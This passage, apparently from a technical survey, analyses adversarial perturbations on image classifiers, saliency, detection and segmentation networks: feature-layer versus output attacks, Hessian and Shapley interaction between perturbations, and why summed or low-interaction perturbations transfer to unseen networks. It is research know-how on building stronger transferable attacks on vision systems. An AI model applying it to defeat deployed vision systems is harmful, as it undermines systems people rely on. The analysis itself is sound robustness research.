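| Feature Disruptive Attack | 0.81 | 0.55 | 4.9 |
| White noise instead of a picture | – | – | 2.8 |

All the attacks had the same pixel limit and number of steps. On Inception-V3, the Feature Disruptive Attack increased the feature distance only from about 0.5 to 0.55, yet it reduced the captions almost to the level of pure noise. The direction in which the features changed evidently mattered much more than their cosine distance from the clean features.

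The classifier's own output shows a similar difference. After a score-based attack on ResNet-152 with the Carlini–Wagner loss, the original label fell on average only to rank 22 out of 1,000, while the Feature Disruptive Attack pushed it down to rank 380. Yet the score-based attack changed slightly more labels on that network, 99.6% against 97.7%, so ranking the two attacks by the share of changed labels would give the wrong order for their effect on captioning.

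The result of a subtraction test therefore depends on where one measures it. Subtracting a PGD perturbation from a Feature Disruptive one might restore the class scores but leave the captions useless.

Two related papers also support attacking hidden layers when the target network is unfamiliar. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack* (2020) reports that its feature-based attacks were considerably stronger than output-layer attacks in three transfer settings and disrupted the intermediate layers more. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) found that perturbing features close to the class scores made the attack too specific to one network. Perturbing early-layer features produced strong untargeted attacks, apparently because the disturbance grew as it passed through the network.

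These losses also differ in whether they fix the sign of a perturbation, which matters as much for subtraction as the choice of layer.

| Hidden-layer loss | Slope at the clean picture | What fixes the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to a guide's features | Not zero | The guide |
| Projection on an earlier attack's feature change | Not zero | The earlier attack |
| Weak against strong activations | Generally not zero | Which activations were strong |
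| Distance from the picture's own features | Zero | Starting noise or numerical error |

Only the last row has an untargeted distance loss, whose sign is arbitrary. Borji and colleagues used this loss for their untargeted feature-space attacks, so their difficulty with signs comes from the loss and not from the hidden layer.

### Depth, receptive field and sparsity in saliency models

Borji and colleagues ran targeted attacks on different layers of several saliency models and measured how close the output came to the guide's map. Attacks on deeper layers generally worked better, and attacks on the shallowest layers usually failed. The chain rule makes such a trend likely, because fewer layers lie between a deeper layer and the output, and at the last layer the two kinds of attack are the same.

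The trend isn't smooth, however. In GazeGAN-1, the network used for the subtraction test, attacking the sixth of 17 layers already worked about as well as attacking deeper layers, including the output. In one version of SALICON, success jumped at the twelfth layer, where two parallel sub-networks merge. An attack on an earlier layer controls only one of these sub-networks.

The failure of attacks on shallow layers can be reconciled with the strong early-layer attacks in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, because those attacks were untargeted. An untargeted attack benefits from any disturbance that grows, while a targeted attack has to steer the disturbance to a particular map, which is harder when many layers remain.

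Borji and colleagues also varied the number of feature maps in the loss. For GazeGAN-2, an attack using 32 of the 1,024 maps worked about as well as one using all of them. For the SALICON model, even 64 maps worked somewhat less well than the full set. They attribute this to redundancy in GazeGAN's features. In terms of the chain rule, redundant features have nearly parallel rows in $J_1$, so an attack that moves a few of them moves the others too. If so, the 992 maps outside the loss are less free to vary than 992 independent maps would be.

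The attack failed when it matched each feature map of the attacked picture with a different map of the guide. The late layers use each feature map differently, so producing the right activity in the wrong map does not produce the guide's output.

Attacking layers with larger receptive fields, where a larger region of the picture can influence each unit, gave less visible perturbations by both L2 size and SSIM, a measure of perceived similarity. In SalGAN, which compresses the picture into features and then expands them into a saliency map, the sparsest perturbations came from attacking the middle layer, which has 1,024 feature maps of only 6 by 8 values. Borji and colleagues suggest that attacking this layer can redirect attention to one region without disturbing the background.

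A comparison at equal damage would make this more convincing, since a weaker attack may also leave a fainter pattern. SalGAN also lacks the U-Net shortcuts that carry detail around GazeGAN's middle layers. With shortcuts, the full Jacobian at a middle layer is

$$J=J_2J_1+J_s,$$

where $J_s$ collects the paths that avoid the attacked layer. An output-space attack then has an extra term, $J_s^{\top}g$, which need not be a combination of the rows of $J_1$. This term could make output-space perturbations denser, because it reaches the pixels through layers with high resolution. It also means that two perturbations can cancel in the attacked layer and still change the output through the shortcuts.

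In SalGAN-1, attacks on the output and attacks on hidden layers both began to degrade the features at about the seventh layer, judging by the similarity between clean and attacked feature maps. This seems to differ from the result for Ganeshan and colleagues' classifiers, where an attack on the output left much of the hidden information intact. The task may explain the difference. Changing a label requires changing the features along one direction, whereas moving attention across a whole map probably requires a much broader change.

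### The asymmetry between the two subtractions

None of this yet explains why output-space perturbations weakened feature-space attacks more than feature-space perturbations weakened output-space attacks. If $a$ is the output-space perturbation and $b$ is the feature-space one, the two experiments leave $a-b$ and $b-a$. To first order, these shift the output equally far in opposite directions.

This also undercuts Borji and colleagues' density explanation. Subtracting the dense pattern from the sparse one leaves the same remainder as subtracting the sparse one from the dense one, with the sign reversed, so density can explain why the remainder is large but not why the two orders would differ.

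Any difference has to come from somewhere else, and the simplest cases reduce each attack's effect on the output to one number.

| Measure of damage | $a$ alone | $b$ alone | $a-b$ | $b-a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for both signs | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Same for both signs | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Depends on the sign | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.7 |

In the first row, subtraction weakens the output-space attack from 1.0 to 0.7, but it overshoots the feature-space attack and raises that attack's damage from 0.3 to 0.7. This is the opposite of what Borji and colleagues reported.

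The second row does match their description. The feature-space attack loses half its effect, while the output-space attack stays as strong as before. This requires the feature-space attack to start out twice as strong as the output-space attack, or between one and two times as strong if the two attacks shift the map in somewhat different directions.

It is unclear whether the attacks differed in this way. Borji and colleagues' table of attack strengths covers only hidden-layer attacks, and the CC of −0.424 for GazeGAN-1 comes from an attack on its first decoder layer. An output-space attack on CC targets nearly the same quantity they measured, so one would expect it to be at least as strong. Unequal starting damage also can't make the remaining damage differ between the two orders. Borji and colleagues describe their measurement as the performance drop caused by the modified picture, so if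 those drops differed between the two orders, the second row can't explain the difference.

The result in the third row requires a measure that treats the two signs differently, but not an unusually strong feature-space attack. CC is such a measure when the reference is a map of human fixations. Suppose people's attention is $(0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$ and the model predicts $(0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1)$, which gives a CC of 0.87. Shifting the prediction by $(0.1, -0.1, 0, 0)$ raises CC to 0.98, and the opposite shift lowers it to 0.58. When the reference is the model's own clean map, the same two shifts give CCs of 0.95 and 0.90, which is much closer to symmetric.

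If the output-space perturbation is stronger and tends to move the map away from human attention, $b-a$ would move it towards human attention. The feature-space attack would then appear to do no damage, while $a-b$ would still do most of the original damage. But the −0.7 in the table can't be literal, because CC can rise by at most 0.204 above GazeGAN-1's clean value, whereas the untargeted attack lowered it by 1.220. At that size, reversing the perturbation cannot produce an equal and opposite change in CC, so the curvature of the network or of the measure must play a part.

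ReLU units show how curvature in the network could give a perturbation and its negative quite different effects. If the input to a unit is −0.1, raising it by 0.5 gives an output of 0.4, while lowering it by 0.5 leaves the output at zero. Such differences can arise once the perturbations are large enough to switch units on or off.

The size of the perturbations in the subtraction test is uncertain. The printed rule multiplies the scaled gradient by 0.07 and then by the step size of 0.002, so one step changes a pixel value by at most 0.00014. Reaching 0.07 would take 500 steps, compared with 35 if each step were 0.002. After the 20 iterations in which most losses changed rapidly, the perturbation would be at most 0.0028, which is less than one brightness level out of 255. The first-order rule would be more believable at that size, but the large drops in CC suggest either longer attacks or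 larger steps.

The cause of the asymmetry can be identified by measuring how far the maps for $x+a-b$ and $x+b-a$ are from the clean output map, using a measure that ignores the sign of the change, such as Euclidean distance. If the two distances differ, the first-order rule has failed because of curvature. If the distances agree but the CC scores against the human map differ, the asymmetry comes from the choice of measure. If the distances and the CC scores both agree, the two attacks must have done unequal damage to begin with, which the maps for $x+a$ and $x+b$ would confirm.

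## When the effects of two perturbations add and when they interact

Under the first-order rule, two perturbations together have exactly the sum of their separate effects. The interaction is the departure from this sum. For a loss $L$ at a picture $x$, it is

$$I(a,b)=L(x+a+b)-L(x+a)-L(x+b)+L(x).$$

If the interaction term is positive, $a$ and $b$ together raise the loss by more than the sum of their separate increases. If it is negative, they raise the loss by less than that sum. To study subtraction, we replace $b$ with $-b$.

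A second-order expansion gives the leading term. With gradient $g$ and Hessian $H$,

$$L(x+d)\approx L(x)+g^{\top}d+\tfrac12\,d^{\top}Hd.$$

Inserting $a+b$, $a$ and $b$ for $d$ makes the constant and gradient terms drop out, which leaves

$$I(a,b)\approx\tfrac12\left[(a+b)^{\top}H(a+b)-a^{\top}Ha-b^{\top}Hb\right]=a^{\top}Hb.$$

Halving both perturbations halves their first-order effects but cuts the interaction term $a^{\top}Hb$ to a quarter, so the effects of very small perturbations nearly add. For larger perturbations, the exact interaction of a smooth loss is the average of $a^{\top}Hb$ over the parallelogram with corners $x$, $x+a$, $x+b$ and $x+a+b$. Curvature anywhere in that region can affect the interaction, even if the loss is flat at $x$.

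Two perturbations can cancel without interacting. Under the linear score $3x_1+x_2$, the changes $a$ and $-a$ shift the score by $+0.3$ and $-0.3$, which sum to zero with no interaction. A smooth distance loss has no first-order term at the clean picture, so any cancellation there comes entirely from interaction. In the earlier two-pixel example, each of two copies of $(1,0)$ does damage of 2 on its own, and subtracting one from the other gives $2+2-4=0$, where the $-4$ is the interaction.

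### Interaction from the loss and from the network

Cross-entropy makes perturbations interact even if the class scores respond linearly. Suppose the two-class classifier has a margin of 4, and $a$ and $b$ each lower it by 2.5. Their effects on the margin add exactly, but the cross-entropy rises from 0.018 to 0.201 under either perturbation alone and to 1.313 under both. The interaction is 0.929, more than 70% of the joint increase.

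With more classes, let $u=Ja$ and $w=Jb$ be the two score shifts. If the scores are linear, the leading term becomes

$$a^{\top}Hb=\sum_k p_k u_k w_k-\Big(\sum_k p_k u_k\Big)\Big(\sum_k p_k w_k\Big),$$

the covariance of the two shifts across the classes, weighted by the network's probabilities. Suppose the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first class is correct. Two perturbations that each raise the second score by one point have a leading term of 0.16. If one of them raises the third score instead, the term is −0.02. Attacks that favour the same wrong class reinforce each other, while attacks that favour different ones get slightly in each other's way.

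The network itself can also make perturbations interact. Suppose a ReLU unit supports a wrong class and its input $u$ is $-0.3$ on the clean picture. Neither of two perturbations that each raise $u$ by 0.2 changes the unit's output alone, but together they switch the unit on. Now suppose the unit supports the right class and $u=0.3$. If two perturbations each lower $u$ by 0.3, either one alone removes all of the unit's evidence for that class, so applying both removes no more.

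| Unit supports | Damage of $a$ | Damage of $b$ | Damage of $a+b$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong class | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| The right class | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

In both cases the Hessian at the clean picture is zero, so the estimate $a^{\top}Hb$ is zero even though the perturbations interact. The estimate also implies that $I(a,-b) = -I(a,b)$, which is false here because both units give zero interaction when $b$ is subtracted but not when it is added. We therefore can't infer the effect of subtracting one perturbation from another from an experiment that adds them.

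### Directions along which effects nearly add

Suppose that a class score splits into two parts,

$$F(x)\approx G(x_d)+K(x_\perp),$$

where $x_d$ is the picture's component along a direction $d$ and $x_\perp$ is everything at right angles to it. A perturbation along $d$ and one at right angles to $d$ then have no interaction in that score. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, report directions for which this approximately holds.

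To find these directions for a given class, they took pictures that the network assigned to other classes and used DeepFool to move each one to the boundary with the chosen class. There they computed the Hessian of the difference between the two class scores. They averaged these Hessians over the pictures and took the eigenvectors of the average, ranked by how strongly the boundary curves along each one. A ReLU network's boundary is made of flat pieces, so they estimated the curvature from differences between gradients at nearby points, which smooths over the kinks.

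They then moved randomly chosen test pictures along one direction at a time and plotted the class score. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the curves for the class "frog" had nearly the same shape for most pictures and differed mainly in height. Adding a faint diamond pattern made the network classify a deer as a frog, and the effect depended little on what else the picture contained. The scores hardly changed along directions with almost no curvature.

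The most curved directions also had a nearly symmetric effect. Adding the diamond pattern raised the frog score, and so did subtracting it. This complicates the rule that label losses fix the sign of a perturbation, because a large enough step either way along such a direction can reach the same wrong class. Jetley and colleagues suggest that networks learn to ignore the sign because objects of the same class vary in contrast in nature, such as black and white birds against a blue sky. Networks trained on MNIST may be an exception, since its digits always have the same contrast.

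The study claims that "at least some key components" are separable, and it supports this with plots rather than a numerical score. This is much weaker than claiming that all the important directions are separable, which would mean that two attacks interact only through directions they share. Part of the result also holds by construction, because two different eigenvectors $v_i$ and $v_j$ of a Hessian satisfy $v_i^{\top}Hv_j=0$, so the averaged second-order interaction between them is zero. The plots add evidence that the pattern extends to natural images away from the boundary and to large steps.

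A related prediction has been tested quantitatively. If the response to one direction doesn't depend on the others, a network should stay vulnerable along the directions that remain after some are removed. Jetley and colleagues shrank 2,000 ImageNet photographs and their perturbations from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarged them again, which removes some directions. The share of DeepFool perturbations that still changed AlexNet's label fell from 100% to 41.65%, and making the perturbations ten times as long raised it to 88.30%. This fits separability, but perturbations ten times as long would probably change more labels even if the directions interacted.

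Separability also applies only to the scores. Cross-entropy can bring the interaction back, as in the two-class example.

### Sharing the credit within one perturbation

The effects of the parts of a single perturbation may also add or interact. Researchers divide the perturbation into units, such as pixels or square regions, and measure each unit's contribution to the attack with the Shapley value. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced this value in 1953 to divide a reward among cooperating players.

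Consider a perturbation with three regions. The table gives the damage $v$ from applying the perturbation only in the regions listed.

| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Region 1 does damage alone, while regions 2 and 3 add damage only when both are present. The Shapley value of a region is the damage it adds when the regions join one by one, averaged over all six possible orders. Region 2 adds nothing in the two orders where it comes first, or in the one where it comes second, after region 1. It adds 3 when it comes second, after region 3, and 2 in each of the two orders where it comes last. Its value is therefore $(3+2+2)/6\approx1.17$. Region 3 has the same value and region 1 has 1.67, so the three values add up to the total damage of 4.

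The Shapley interaction of two regions is a weighted average of $I(a,b)$ over all combinations of the other regions. For regions 2 and 3, the formula gives $3-0-0+0=3$ without region 1 and $4-2-2+2=2$ with it, so the interaction is 2.5. For regions 1 and 2, the formula gives 0 without region 3 and −1 with it, so the interaction is −0.5.

A perturbation with $n$ regions has $2^n$ combinations, far too many to test. The average over all pairs is much cheaper:

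$$\frac{1}{n-1}\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[v(\text{all})-v(\text{all but }i)-v(i)+v(\text{none})\big].$$

The expression in brackets is $I(a,b)$ again, where $a$ is the change in region $i$ and $b$ is the rest of the perturbation. In the example, it equals −1, 2 and 2 for the three regions. The mean of these values is 1, and dividing by $n-1=2$ gives 0.5, the same as averaging 2.5, −0.5 and −0.5 directly. With 256 regions, the calculation using the bracketed expression takes 514 pictures.

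### Splitting a perturbation into components

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, used Shapley values to split targeted perturbations into components that should work almost independently. The reward was the target class's score minus the true class's score. They started from blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, merged groups of four neighbouring blocks whose interaction was strong, then merged the resulting groups the same way. They measured strength by the interaction's absolute value, so a component could contain parts that worked against each other.

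The components often didn't match anything a person would recognise. For example, one covered a girl's neck, her hair and some unrelated areas. The components changed with adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked pictures. The table compares normally and adversarially trained networks on photographs of birds (CUB) and everyday objects (VOC).

| Network | Mostly on the object, CUB | Mostly on the object, VOC | Mainly lower the true class, CUB | Mainly lower the true class, VOC |
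|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 63.8% → 80.8% | 55.6% → 90.4% | 62.8% → 77.9% | 34.9% → 55.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 69.0% → 78.6% | 66.2% → 85.7% | 44.0% → 68.4% | 43.8% → 63.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 62.6% → 84.9% | 60.8% → 89.2% | 58.2% → 82.8% | 31.6% → 48.2% |

After adversarial training, an attack depended more on changing the object and weakening the correct class, and less on strengthening the target class. The images were cropped to the object, which makes a high share on the object easier to reach, but this applies equally to both kinds of network.

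It is less certain that the components are independent, because the formula as printed can miss cooperation within a group. It takes the Shapley value of a group treated as one player and subtracts the members' ordinary Shapley values, which already include the members' cooperation with each other. In the three-region example, regions 2 and 3 together receive 2.5 as one player and $1.17+1.17=2.33$ as two, so the formula gives only 0.17, although neither region does anything without the other. If the total damage were 5 instead of 4, region 1 would be fully independent and the formula would give zero. The formula responds to cooperation between several members of the group and regions outside it. This conclusion is based on the printed formula, and the code may have computed something else. The comparison in the table still describes the components that the procedure found, but they may not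 be the groups of pixels that cooperate most.

Wang and colleagues compared the regions that mattered to an L2 attack with those that mattered to an L-infinity attack. A region mattered if forbidding changes there forced the attack to become larger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the two maps averaged 0.68 to 0.76 across networks and datasets, while the overlap between the sizes of the pixel changes averaged 0.47 to 0.67. Unrelated maps with evenly spread values would overlap by 0.5. The two attacks therefore seem to rely on similar regions despite distributing their changes quite differently, but each average covers only ten pictures.

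### Interaction and transfer

The same research group had argued earlier, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020), that a perturbation whose parts interact strongly is overfitted to the network it came from, so it should transfer badly to other networks.

Their argument starts from the difference between one large step and many small ones. Along an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue $\lambda$, $m$ gradient steps of size $\alpha$ move the picture in proportion to

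$$\frac{(1+\alpha\lambda)^m-1}{\lambda},$$

while a single step of size $\alpha m$ moves it in proportion to $\alpha m$ whatever the curvature. With ten steps of 0.1, the factor is 7.0 for $\lambda=4$ and 1.6 for $\lambda=1$, compared with 1 for the single step. Many steps thus favour the directions in which the loss curves upwards most. To second order, the sum of the interactions within a perturbation $\delta$ is $\delta^{\top}H\delta$ if each unit's interaction with itself counts too, so this sum grows as well. Part of that growth comes from the greater length of the perturbation, but the difference also appeared in an experiment with perturbations of equal size. Earlier work had found that multi-step attacks transfer less well than single-step ones, which suggested the link.

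The group then used different attack settings to make perturbations of equal L2 size on two ResNets and two DenseNets. Perturbations made on one type of network did less damage to the other type when their average interaction was larger. The table covers three attacks: PGD, a second that favours gradients through skip connections, and a third that averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture. Each cell gives the average interaction, then the mean of the published success rates on the six or seven other networks.

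| Perturbations made on | PGD | Skip connections | Noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 0.422; 43.7% | −0.012; 74.1% | 0.097; 70.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.926; 39.3% | 0.037; 72.3% | 0.270; 72.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.909; 52.8% | 0.395; 77.2% | 0.242; 82.6% |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.784; 51.3% | 0.308; 79.3% | 0.137; 80.1% |

Within each row, attacks with less interaction transfer better, except for a near tie on ResNet-152. The pattern doesn't hold between rows. PGD has less than half as much interaction on ResNet-34 as on DenseNet-121, but it transfers worse from ResNet-34.

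Wang and colleagues also added a penalty on interaction to the PGD attack. The success rate of perturbations made on DenseNet-201 and tested on Inception-v4 rose from 37.6% to 63.0%, and the rate for most other pairs of networks rose by more than 10 percentage points. When they attacked three networks jointly, the penalty lowered success on ResNet-152, one of the three, from 99.9% to 94.1%. This is consistent with the idea that interaction partly reflects how closely a perturbation fits the networks used to make it. Perturbations made with the interaction penalty and no classification loss still transferred moderately well.

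The experiments measured damage as the margin between class scores, whereas the theory uses the Hessian of a smooth loss. In a ReLU network, the margin is linear around almost every picture, so its Hessian is zero there and the measured interaction must come from kinks, such as those where units switch on or off. The group replaced the ReLUs with a smooth function when it checked the size of the Hessian's entries.

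Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, extended the theory to twelve methods, including the Intermediate Level Attack. All twelve reduce interaction, assuming a cross-entropy loss, no terms above second order, no significant switching of units, and no sign or clipping steps. They also propose an explanation for why attacks with less interaction transfer better. If "dog" is the only likely alternative to "cat" for one network, an attack pushes a cat picture towards "dog", which works badly on a network whose second most likely class is "horse". When probability is spread more evenly over the wrong classes, there is less interaction and the attack is less specialised. Zhang and colleagues concede that transfer depends on how two networks differ, which a theory about one network cannot predict, so this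 step rests on assumptions about typical networks.

The link may not hold for every architecture. Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification*, studied high-order interactions, which are interactions between two pixels when most other pixels are present. Attacked pictures with more of this interaction transferred better if the attack was generated on ResNet-18 but worse if it was generated on Swin-T, a vision transformer. They measured interactions between pixels of the attacked picture, which they masked or left visible, rather than between units of the perturbation. The result doesn't directly contradict the earlier studies for this reason, but it makes a single rule for all networks less likely.

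Curvature may explain the link without any need for cooperation, since $\delta^{\top}H\delta$ is also the curvature of the loss along the perturbation. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) compared nine attacks and found that those ending in flatter regions of the loss transferred better. The rank correlations between transfer and two measures of sharpness ranged from −0.87 to −1. According to the theory in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025), flatness helps if the difference between the source and target networks is controlled. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) argues that an attack can reach a region that looks flat and still overfit to its source network.

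### Whole perturbations as players

The transfer studies measure interaction only between parts of a single perturbation, but the players can also be two complete perturbations from different losses. With two players there are no others to average over, so the Shapley interaction is $I(a,b)$. The group formula from the component study, as printed, would always give zero here, because two players together always receive the whole reward, whether or not they are merged.

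A subtraction test requires the loss at the four pictures $x$, $x+a$, $x-b$ and $x+a-b$. Borji and colleagues reported no result for $x-b$, so nobody can calculate the interaction from their data. The missing value could change the interpretation considerably. Suppose a saliency model has a CC of 0.80 on $x$, 0.40 on $x+a$, and 0.60 on both $x-b$ and $x+a-b$. Subtracting $b$ from $x+a$ then recovers half of the CC lost to $a$. If the effects had added, the CC on $x+a-b$ would have been 0.20, so the interaction is +0.40, as large as the damage from $a$. If the CC on $x-b$ had instead been 1.00, the same recovery to 0.60 would have involved no interaction.

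The method extends to more than two perturbations. Four perturbations, made with KL, CC, L1 and NSS, require 16 pictures for each photograph, one for each combination. The Shapley interaction between KL and CC is then an average over which of the other two are present. As before, the perturbations need to be the same size, because interaction grows quickly with size, and shuffled copies can serve as a control.

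## Adding perturbations made for different models, attack types and inputs

Experiments that add whole perturbations to a clean picture also provide evidence about cancellation, because two attacks that push a network in opposite directions should do less damage together than the stronger one does alone.

### Sums across networks

Xie and colleagues attacked segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel, and detection networks, which draw boxes around objects and name them. For each pixel or box that the network still gets right, the attack raises the score of a randomly chosen wrong class and lowers the score of the correct one. It stops when the network gets every pixel or box wrong, or after 150 to 200 steps. The loss is a difference between class scores, so it is a label loss, and the sign of the perturbation is not arbitrary.

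The table gives detection accuracy (mean average precision, in per cent) for two detectors of the same design, one built on the network ZFNet and one on VGG. The last column gives the accuracy for R-FCN, which the attack never used.

| Perturbation | ZFNet detector | VGG detector | R-FCN (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.07 | 72.07 | 78.06 |
| From the ZFNet detector | 1.95 | 68.17 | 74.68 |
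| From the VGG detector | 58.58 | 3.36 | 72.78 |
| Sum of both | 2.13 | 4.28 | 67.25 |
| Sum of both, shuffled | 61.09 | 71.78 | 77.71 |

Each perturbation ruins the detector it was made for and barely affects the other, and their sum ruins both. Shuffling the sum removes nearly all of the damage, as it does for single perturbations.

The two attacks interfere with each other slightly. The VGG detector scores 3.36 under its own perturbation and 4.28 under the sum, although the added ZFNet perturbation is mildly harmful by itself. A score this close to zero leaves little room for extra damage, but the same effect appeared at a higher score. A perturbation from a VGG segmentation network reduced the score of a second VGG segmentation network, trained on slightly more pictures, from 67.09 to 16.36. Adding a perturbation from an AlexNet segmentation network, which alone would have lowered the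 score by 0.55, raised it to 17.59, still far below the original score.

Xie and colleagues conclude that the drop caused by summed perturbations roughly equals the sum of the drops each causes separately. Their figures support this only loosely. The next table compares the two on networks that were not used to make the perturbations.

| Network tested | Source of the perturbations | Separate drops, added up | Drop under the sum |
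|---|---|---|---|
| R-FCN, ResNet-50 version | Two detectors | 9.96 | 12.47 |
| R-FCN, ResNet-101 version | Two detectors | 8.66 | 10.81 |
| R-FCN, ResNet-101 version | Two detectors, two segmentation networks | 19.35 | 15.68 |
| DeepLab segmentation network | Two segmentation networks | 2.79 | 2.85 |
| VGG detector | One detector, two segmentation networks | 15.06 | 21.36 |
| ZFNet detector | One detector, two segmentation networks | 4.68 | 3.49 |

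The interaction is positive in four rows and negative in two. The four-way sum was tested on only 110 pictures, so its shortfall may be partly due to chance. On those pictures, adding the AlexNet segmentation perturbation to the other three lowered R-FCN's score by 0.71 points, compared with 3.11 when used alone.

The VGG detector, in the fifth row, loses the most points. One of the three perturbations came from a segmentation network also built on VGG, and this perturbation alone lowered the detector's score by 12.55 points. Networks with the same architecture therefore share a good deal of vulnerability even if they perform different tasks.

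### How much of the gain is size

Xie and colleagues did not compare their summed perturbations with a single perturbation scaled up to the same size, but their figures allow a rough estimate.

One of the four summed perturbations, made for the VGG detector, had an average size of $1.5\times10^{-3}$ and lowered R-FCN's score by 5.70 points. The sum of all four had a size of $4.0\times10^{-3}$ and lowered the score by 15.68. If damage grows in proportion to size, enlarging the VGG perturbation to $4.0\times10^{-3}$ would lower the score by about 15.2, so the sum might have no advantage over a stronger attack on one well-chosen network. This estimate is crude because the sizes come from different sets of pictures and damage may not be proportional to size.

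In this case, "roughly orthogonal" seems to be true of the pixels as well as of the networks' responses. The sum of the four perturbations would have a size of about $4.8\times10^{-3}$ if they were at right angles, and $9.4\times10^{-3}$ if they all pointed in the same direction. The measured size is below both, so the perturbations had little in common as patterns, unless they were much smaller on the second set of pictures.

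### Superimposed examples

Liang and Samavi (2021), in *Towards Robust Deep Learning With Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers*, combined attacks on networks that were much more alike. For each of two datasets, they trained 50 networks with the same architecture but different values of a constant that controls how sharply the softmax separates the classes. Each MNIST network also had its own 1,100 training pictures, while the CIFAR-10 networks all had the same 45,000. The researchers made targeted Carlini–Wagner examples on individual networks, chose those with the smallest perturbations, and superimposed two or three of them.

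With two examples, the average accuracy of a single network fell from 96.80% to 55.30% on MNIST and from 79.53% to 66.48% on CIFAR-10. With three, it fell from 95.50% to 21.90% on MNIST and from 84.80% to 69.29% on CIFAR-10. The starting accuracies vary because each test used a different small set of pictures, 30 for the pairs and 20 for the triples.

The difference between the datasets is clearer when all 50 networks vote. The table gives the share of votes that ended in the right label and the share that ended in the attacker's target.

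| Examples combined | MNIST, right | MNIST, target | CIFAR-10, right | CIFAR-10, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90.5% | 3.0% | 89.3% | 1.4% |
| Two | 66.3% | 13.3% | 85.9% | 1.1% |
| Three | 22.2% | 59.4% | 88.9% | 0.6% |

On MNIST, the attacks evidently had something in common that pushed most networks towards the target, and this shared effect became stronger with each example added. On CIFAR-10, almost none of the votes went to the target, however many examples were combined. A likely reason is that turning one digit into another requires ink in particular places, which are similar for most networks.

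Perturbation size is again a confounder. When the reported averages are weighted by outcome, the MNIST perturbations were about 16%, 18% and 27% of the length of the picture for one, two and three examples. Going from one to two examples lowered accuracy by 24 points with little increase in size, but going from two to three made the perturbation about 50% larger. On CIFAR-10 the size stayed near 4% throughout, which may be why the vote hardly changed. Liang and Samavi do not say whether they superimposed the examples by adding the perturbations or by averaging the pictures, and they include no control of equal size.

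### Why a sum can transfer better

Suppose $n$ perturbations all have length 1, and each consists of a part they share and a part of its own:

$$a_i=\sqrt{c}\,s+\sqrt{1-c}\,u_i.$$

Here $s$ and all the $u_i$ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so $c$ is the share of each perturbation's squared length (its energy) that is common to all. When we add the perturbations, the shared parts line up and the individual parts do not:

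$$\Big\|\sum_i a_i\Big\|^2=n^2c+n(1-c).$$

The first term belongs to the shared part. Its fraction of the total is

$$\frac{n^2c}{n^2c+n(1-c)}=\frac{nc}{nc+1-c}.$$

For $c=0.1$, this fraction is 10% for one perturbation, 31% for the sum of four and 50% for the sum of nine. If an unseen network responds only to $s$, it responds to a larger fraction of the sum than of any single perturbation.

Without rescaling, most of the gain is just length. The table separates the two effects for $c=0.1$.

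| Perturbations added | Length of the sum | Length of the shared part | Shared part after rescaling the sum to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 2.28 | 1.26 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 4.02 | 2.85 | 0.71 |

Adding four perturbations makes the shared part four times as long. A factor of 2.28 comes from the greater total size, which an attacker could also get by enlarging a single perturbation. The remaining factor of 1.75 comes from the shared part being a larger proportion of the total.

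In this model, the cosine between any two perturbations is $c$. At $c=0.1$ they are 84° apart, yet each has a cosine of 0.32 with the shared direction. Perturbations can therefore be nearly orthogonal, like those in the sums by Xie and colleagues, and still overlap usefully. The shared part could be the kind of pattern that emerges from averaging perturbations over many networks.

The model depends on the perturbations having equal lengths. If one is much longer than the rest, it dominates the sum, and the fraction of shared energy rises more slowly. In the four-way sum above, the longest perturbation was nearly twice the length of the shortest. Scaling all four to the same length before adding them would give a better mixture. The signs must also agree, because a shared direction that enters half the perturbations as $s$ and half as $-s$ cancels out. Untargeted distance losses, whose sign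 is arbitrary, could easily produce this cancellation.

### When the gradients of two models conflict

An attacker with access to several networks can also compute one perturbation for all of them by following the sum of their gradients. If the gradients point in partly opposite directions, some of the progress is lost. Let the gradients of two networks' losses be $g_1$ and $g_2$. A small step along $g_1+g_2$ changes the first network's loss in proportion to

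$$\|g_1\|^2+g_1^{\top}g_2.$$

A step along the sum of the two gradients lowers the first network's loss if the second gradient has a component opposite to $g_1$ that is longer than $g_1$. The step then makes the first network more accurate.

Suppose two networks have loss gradients $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(-2,2)$, which are 135° apart. A step along their sum, $(-1,2)$, raises the second network's loss quickly but lowers the first's, because the sum's inner product with $g_1$ is −1. If the attacker first scales both gradients to length 1, their sum is about $(0.29, 0.71)$, and a step in that direction raises both losses. Equal lengths guarantee that neither loss falls to first order, but both rise very slowly when the gradients are almost opposite.

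Another remedy is to remove the part of each gradient that opposes the other gradient. In the example, this turns $g_1$ into $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $g_2$ into $(0, 2)$. Their sum, $(0.5, 2.5)$, also raises both losses.

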